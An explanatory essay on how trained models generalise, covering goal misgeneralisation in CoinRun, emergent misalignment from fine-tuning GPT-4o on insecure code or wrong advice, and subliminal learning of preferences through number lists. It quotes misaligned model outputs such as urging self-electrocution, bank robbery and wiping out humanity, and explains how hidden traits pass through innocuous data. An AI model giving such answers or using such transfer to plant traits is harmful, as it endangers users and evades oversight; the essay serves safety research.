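If the earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained only on examples where the two inputs are equal and the output is their sum, such as (1, 1) → 2, (2, 2) → 4 and (3, 3) → 6, then any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. But the prediction for (1, 0) is w₁, which can be any number. More examples of this kind wouldn't help, because all these pairs of weights also have a population risk of zero. This differs from overfitting, which more data from the same source would reduce. Adding one example with unequal inputs, such as (1, 0) → 1, would determine both weights.

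The same happens in any model class that is flexible enough. If f fits the data, and h is zero wherever the source produces examples, then f + h has the same loss as f. The learner's inductive bias determines which of them it returns.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and scores only by getting past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the network still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from failures in which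 the network also loses its skills.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. The trained network got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels. A program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%, because many coins lie along its path. The network may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters.

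Langosco's system had two outputs that learned from the same experience: an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated the future score. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall and hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The actor reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept going right and passed through, leaving the place the critic rated highest. So the same training had produced "keep going right" in the actor and "be at the wall" in the critic, rather than "get the coin" in either.

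More varied data can fix this. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved results, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for a network to find them everywhere. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was originally in the top right corner, the network kept relying on location unless the reward could appear across quite a large area during training.

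Developers also have to know what to vary. In another maze, Langosco's network learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The training data don't show whether the goal was defined by colour or shape, and a person given the same data couldn't tell either.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a smaller data set. The data were 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws nobody had asked for. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

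The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's group had selected and 6% on 48 questions that the group had fixed in advance.

Betley's group used two main controls. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code. It also largely disappeared when the requests said the insecure code was for a security course. The code in that control was almost the same as in the original training data, so the code alone can't explain the change. But a function fitter learns from pairs of requests and answers, and changing the requests changed the pairs.

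Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with many other data sets in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any area made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct ones did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment from a model that had been trained on insecure code.

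How far this generalises to other models is less clear. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen data sets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of some behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, their measure is

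$$
\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}
$$

For instance, a rise from 20% to 60% gives a score of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The average score over behaviours and data sets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Models trained on the same requests with good answers scored near zero, so the bad answers caused the rise, not the requests.

Both extremes may partly reflect the method. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. In Qwen3.8, the fine-tuning method left an important part of most layers unchanged. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once.

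Adding ordinary data to the fine-tuning set can prevent much of the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on bad advice and normal chat. Five showed negligible misalignment on unrelated questions, and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. As in CoinRun, examples that distinguish the narrow behaviour from the broad one help determine what the model learns.

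### Why the broad behaviour and not the narrow one?

A model could fit Betley's data by writing insecure code and staying otherwise unchanged, or by becoming malicious in general. Researchers still disagree about why training often moves models toward the second.

One explanation is that the broad change is easier to find. Anna Soligo and colleagues argue that general misalignment is a more stable solution than a task-specific one and reaches a lower loss (recounted in Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, *Follow the Gradient*, 2026). They also think it has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary text. If they are right, the general solution has the properties that inductive biases usually favour.

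The kernel compares the gradients at two inputs, so researchers can use it to test whether the two behaviours are linked. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 matching secure ones with the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers. A random insecure example had a gradient more similar to those of the harmful answers than a random secure one did 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where chance is 50%. These models had already become misaligned, so the figures don't show that the link existed before training.

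Nadaf looked for the link before training, in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The first training step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. This held for 69% of 75 prompt groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two steps shared. A step on harmless chat favoured misaligned answers even more than a step on insecure code did. After further training, the educational versions gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time and the insecure versions 1.8% to 5.2%, the reverse of Betley's result. The educational control, which is central to many explanations, may therefore not work for every model.

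Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after fine-tuning. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Nadaf found a small set of internal directions that distinguish reckless from cautious speakers. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But removing the identified directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it blocked the narrow behaviour along with the broad one.

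Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that explanations based on an evil persona overlook how much the behaviour depends on the training data. They used the original model's activations to measure the distance between each test prompt and the average training prompt. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Li and colleagues averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best result, so predictions for single prompts would be weaker.

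Their other experiments also point to the data. Changing the format of the training examples while keeping their content, for instance by putting bad medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own "misalignment direction" lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. This is hard to explain if every such data set strengthens the same evil character.

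These results make emergent misalignment look like ordinary generalisation to similar inputs. But the measure of similarity comes from the pretrained model and can't be calculated from the 6,000 coding examples alone. It also did not predict how the answers changed when Li and colleagues reworded a prompt or added a few random tokens to it.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that training data can change a model's answers even when the data seem unrelated to the change. They called this subliminal learning. One copy of a language model, the teacher, receives a hidden instruction such as "You love owls" and continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any output containing more than numbers. They then fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction. The student then names owls as its favourite animal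 much more often than it did before.

The result depends greatly on how the student learns. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher instructed to love cats. The student named cats 3% of the time when they adjusted all the weights freely, and 87% of the time when they used LoRA to limit the change in each weight matrix to rank one. For each method, they chose the step size that gave the strongest effect while the student still wrote coherent text.

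Other restrictions had the same effect. With 10,000 sequences, a student with rank 256 barely acquired the preference, but it acquired the preference strongly with a penalty on the size of its weight changes. More sequences also helped, while repeating a small set did not. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting a student favours simpler changes, and that the simplest change that produces the teacher's numbers also gives the student the preference. They cite Camila Blank and colleagues, who describe the student as learning a fixed push inside the network that imitates the teacher's instruction, much like the constant push in Gröger and colleagues' experiments.

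### Why a gradient step moves the student toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how this can happen. It uses the same first-order approximation as the neural tangent kernel. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a version in symbols, and the argument is easy to follow when the model has a single output.

Suppose both models start with the parameters θ₀, and learning the preference moves the teacher to θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is a direction and ε is small. On any input x, such as a list of numbers, the teacher's output changes by about ε∇f(x)·Δ. The student now takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared gap between its output and the teacher's. Its parameters change by

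$$
\delta\theta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,\big(\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta\big)\,\nabla f(x)
$$

To see whether this moves the student toward the teacher, we take the dot product with Δ:

$$
\delta\theta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,\big(\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta\big)^2\;\ge\;0
$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If Δ came from a gradient step that lowered the loss on questions about animals, the student's loss on those questions either falls or stays the same.

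The two-weight model gives a simple case. Let the input (1, 0) stand for the question about animals and (1, 1) for the number task, and start both models with weights (0, 0). Training the teacher to answer 1 on the animal question moves its weights to (1, 0), so its output on the number task also becomes 1. The student is trained only on the number task, with 1 as the correct output, and gradient descent moves its weights to (0.5, 0.5). Its answer to the animal question rises from 0 to 0.5, although it was never trained on that question.

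Suppose another network represents the number task as (−1, 1). Learning to output 1 for that task moves its weights to (−0.5, 0.5), and its answer to the animal question falls to −0.5. The guarantee requires both models to have the same gradients, so Cloud and colleagues expected to need a shared starting point. Their attempts with independently initialised models failed.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect. It is exact only for small changes, and it assumes that the teacher acquired its preference through a change to its weights, not through an instruction. It also assumes that the student imitates the teacher's full output, whereas in the main experiments the student was trained only on numbers sampled from the teacher.

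Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small language models to test whether teacher and student need a shared starting point. They fine-tuned the teachers to prefer an animal, and trained control students on numbers from a model without that preference. The table shows how often students ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and how much more probability those students gave the animal than their matched controls did.

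| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

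A shared starting point therefore isn't necessary, but in Pythia it makes the effect much stronger. In the OLMo models, sharing the pretraining text mattered slightly more than sharing the starting weights. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text.

Some of the transfer may come simply from how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues made new lists by drawing numbers at random, matching only those frequencies. In Pythia, these lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect, which means much of the signal was in the choice of numbers rather than their order. In OLMo, they preserved only 5% to 36%. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across lists greatly reduced the effect in a larger OpenAI model, so different models may depend on different signals.

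### When the model produces its own training data

In the experiments so far on language models, researchers chose the training examples before fine-tuning began. Reinforcement learning fits the function-fitting picture less well, because the model produces the answers and a grader only scores them. Let π_θ(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and R(y) the reward. Training raises the average reward:

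$$
J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)],\qquad
\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]
$$

The second formula resembles the one for evolution strategies, with random answers in place of random weights. It also resembles log loss, because each step fits the model to its own answers, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. But θ also appears under the expectation, so changing the parameters changes the source of the examples, as it did in the Atari program.

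Suppose a model gives answer A 99.9% of the time and answer B 0.1% of the time, and the reward is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. If B's probability is p, the average reward is 0.5 + 0.5p. The slope of this average with respect to B's score in the softmax is 0.5p(1 − p), or about 0.0005. If a developer had labelled B as the right answer, the slope of the log loss would be 0.999 in magnitude, about 2,000 times as large. In 100 attempts, the model has less than a 10% chance of giving B even once, so what it learns from the reward depends on what it already tends to do.

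Davis accepts that reward-trained systems can be dangerous, and gives the example of a program that learns which actions increase a bank balance, and will learn to favour theft if theft increases it. Davis sees this as fitting the wrong function, and quotes a saying among engineers that people who find a network's behaviour surprising haven't looked closely enough at its training data. This is good advice for a fixed data set, but in reinforcement learning most of the data don't exist until the model produces them. One commenter on Davis's essay thinks that calling a network a function approximator stops being useful once the network helps choose or score its own training data.

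I think the description still works for a single update, where we can treat the current answers and rewards as fixed. It is much less useful for predicting the result of thousands of updates, because we would have to know which answers the model will try, how the grader will score them and how each update will affect the next answers.

Wang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning also causes emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded either inaccurate or accurate answers in four areas. Rewarding inaccurate answers made the model increasingly misaligned on other questions. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona. A single score carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps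 because the model already represents it.

The starting model also mattered more than in ordinary fine-tuning. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the normal version, whereas safety training made no clear difference when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on written answers. They suggest that the initial behaviour matters more when a model learns from its own answers, as the example with A and B would lead us to expect. The comparison isn't direct, though, because it involves two different models.

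### Does a trained network have the loss as its goal?

These experiments bear on Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that minimising even a simple, exact loss does not create a system that represents that loss and keeps pursuing it in new circumstances. His example is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, although people don't explicitly pursue that aim. He thinks this rules out many plans for making AI safe, because they assume that training on a concept produces a system that pursues it.

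Davis agrees with the first claim but asks why anyone would expect or want anything else. A line fitted by least squares contains no squared error. As Davis puts it, "The line is just a line." The loss only determines how the data affect which line we choose. Similarly, if we summarise 0, 0 and 9 with one number, minimising squared error gives the mean, 3, and minimising absolute error gives the median, 0, but neither number contains a rule for minimising anything. Davis concludes that asking what a loss implies makes no sense without the data, and even writes that "the model is the dataset".

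Davis can't rule out that a fitted function contains an agent, but thinks people are more likely to build dangerous agents deliberately, using fitted functions as parts. The essay quotes the engineer Jack Gallagher, who compares the debate to discussing crash tests with people who insist that a car's wheels must be made of little cars.

A commenter on Davis's essay summarises a related argument by Alex Turner about reinforcement learning. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes the system, and doesn't expect the system to value reward for its own sake. For example, if a drug would produce a high reward but the system never took it during training, Turner's argument gives no particular reason to expect the system to seek the drug later, even if it can predict the reward.

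Several commenters think Davis has missed the point. One says that Yudkowsky uses "loss" to mean the loss on particular data, so Davis's request to name the data doesn't answer him. Another points out that a function with the lowest possible loss behaves, on inputs from the training source, exactly as if it were trying to minimize that loss. We can't infer from this how it behaves on other inputs, which are the ones that matter for Yudkowsky's argument.

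Others answer the comparison with cars by saying that, for some tasks, looking ahead is a good way to calculate the output. A strong chess player has to consider possible replies, so training a function to play well may produce one that searches through possible moves. The transformers that learned to fit linear functions to the examples in their input are a milder case, because they do something equivalent to minimising squared error, which a fitted line does not.

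The positions lead to different expectations:

| Position | Expected behaviour on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A system can do very well in training and then pursue something else, however exact the loss was |
| Davis | Behaviour follows from the training data, so close study of the data should prevent most surprises |
| Turner | The system continues the kinds of behaviour that reward strengthened, and need not seek reward itself |
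| Davis's critics | On hard enough tasks the system may plan, and the training data may not show what it will plan for |

CoinRun fits Yudkowsky's prediction about goals, but Davis and Turner can explain it equally well. The network had learned to move right because that had always earned the reward, but getting the coin had earned the same reward. We therefore can't tell from the data and the reward which behaviour to expect.

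Emergent misalignment is a harder case for Davis. According to Li and colleagues, Betley's group discovered it by accident, so even the people who chose the data did not expect it. Li's distance measure partly supports Davis by showing that the effect follows from the training data in a regular way, but the measure relies on the pretrained model's representation of those data.

Subliminal learning is stronger evidence against Davis's slogan that the model is the dataset. Feng's student models had the same starting weights, training sequences and basic loss, yet they preferred cats 3% of the time with one method and 87% with another. But the best explanation of how a preference could pass through numbers is an argument about gradient steps, so function fitting explains this surprising result better than the slogan does.

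None of these language-model experiments shows that training produced an agent that plans toward a goal of its own. They mostly score answers to separate questions, and the misaligned models still answered many questions normally. Yudkowsky's more worrying prediction is about systems that competently pursue an unintended goal in new situations, and the rate of harmful answers is only indirect evidence for that.

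Langosco and colleagues propose a way to detect goals from behaviour alone. They compare how well two explanations predict a path. The first is that the system is heading for some target, and the second is that it follows a fixed response to what is directly in front of it. They tested a path in a simple grid that led efficiently to the place where the target used to be. This path was about eight million times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. The second explanation was slightly better for a path that wandered at random.

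This test can identify an unintended goal, but it can't show whether the system plans, because a stored habit of heading for one place could produce the same path. Researchers could better test the critics' claim by training a model on planning problems too varied for stored habits to solve, with two goals that always agree in training. They could then separate the goals, see which one the model pursues, and change its internal steps to find out whether they contain a plan.
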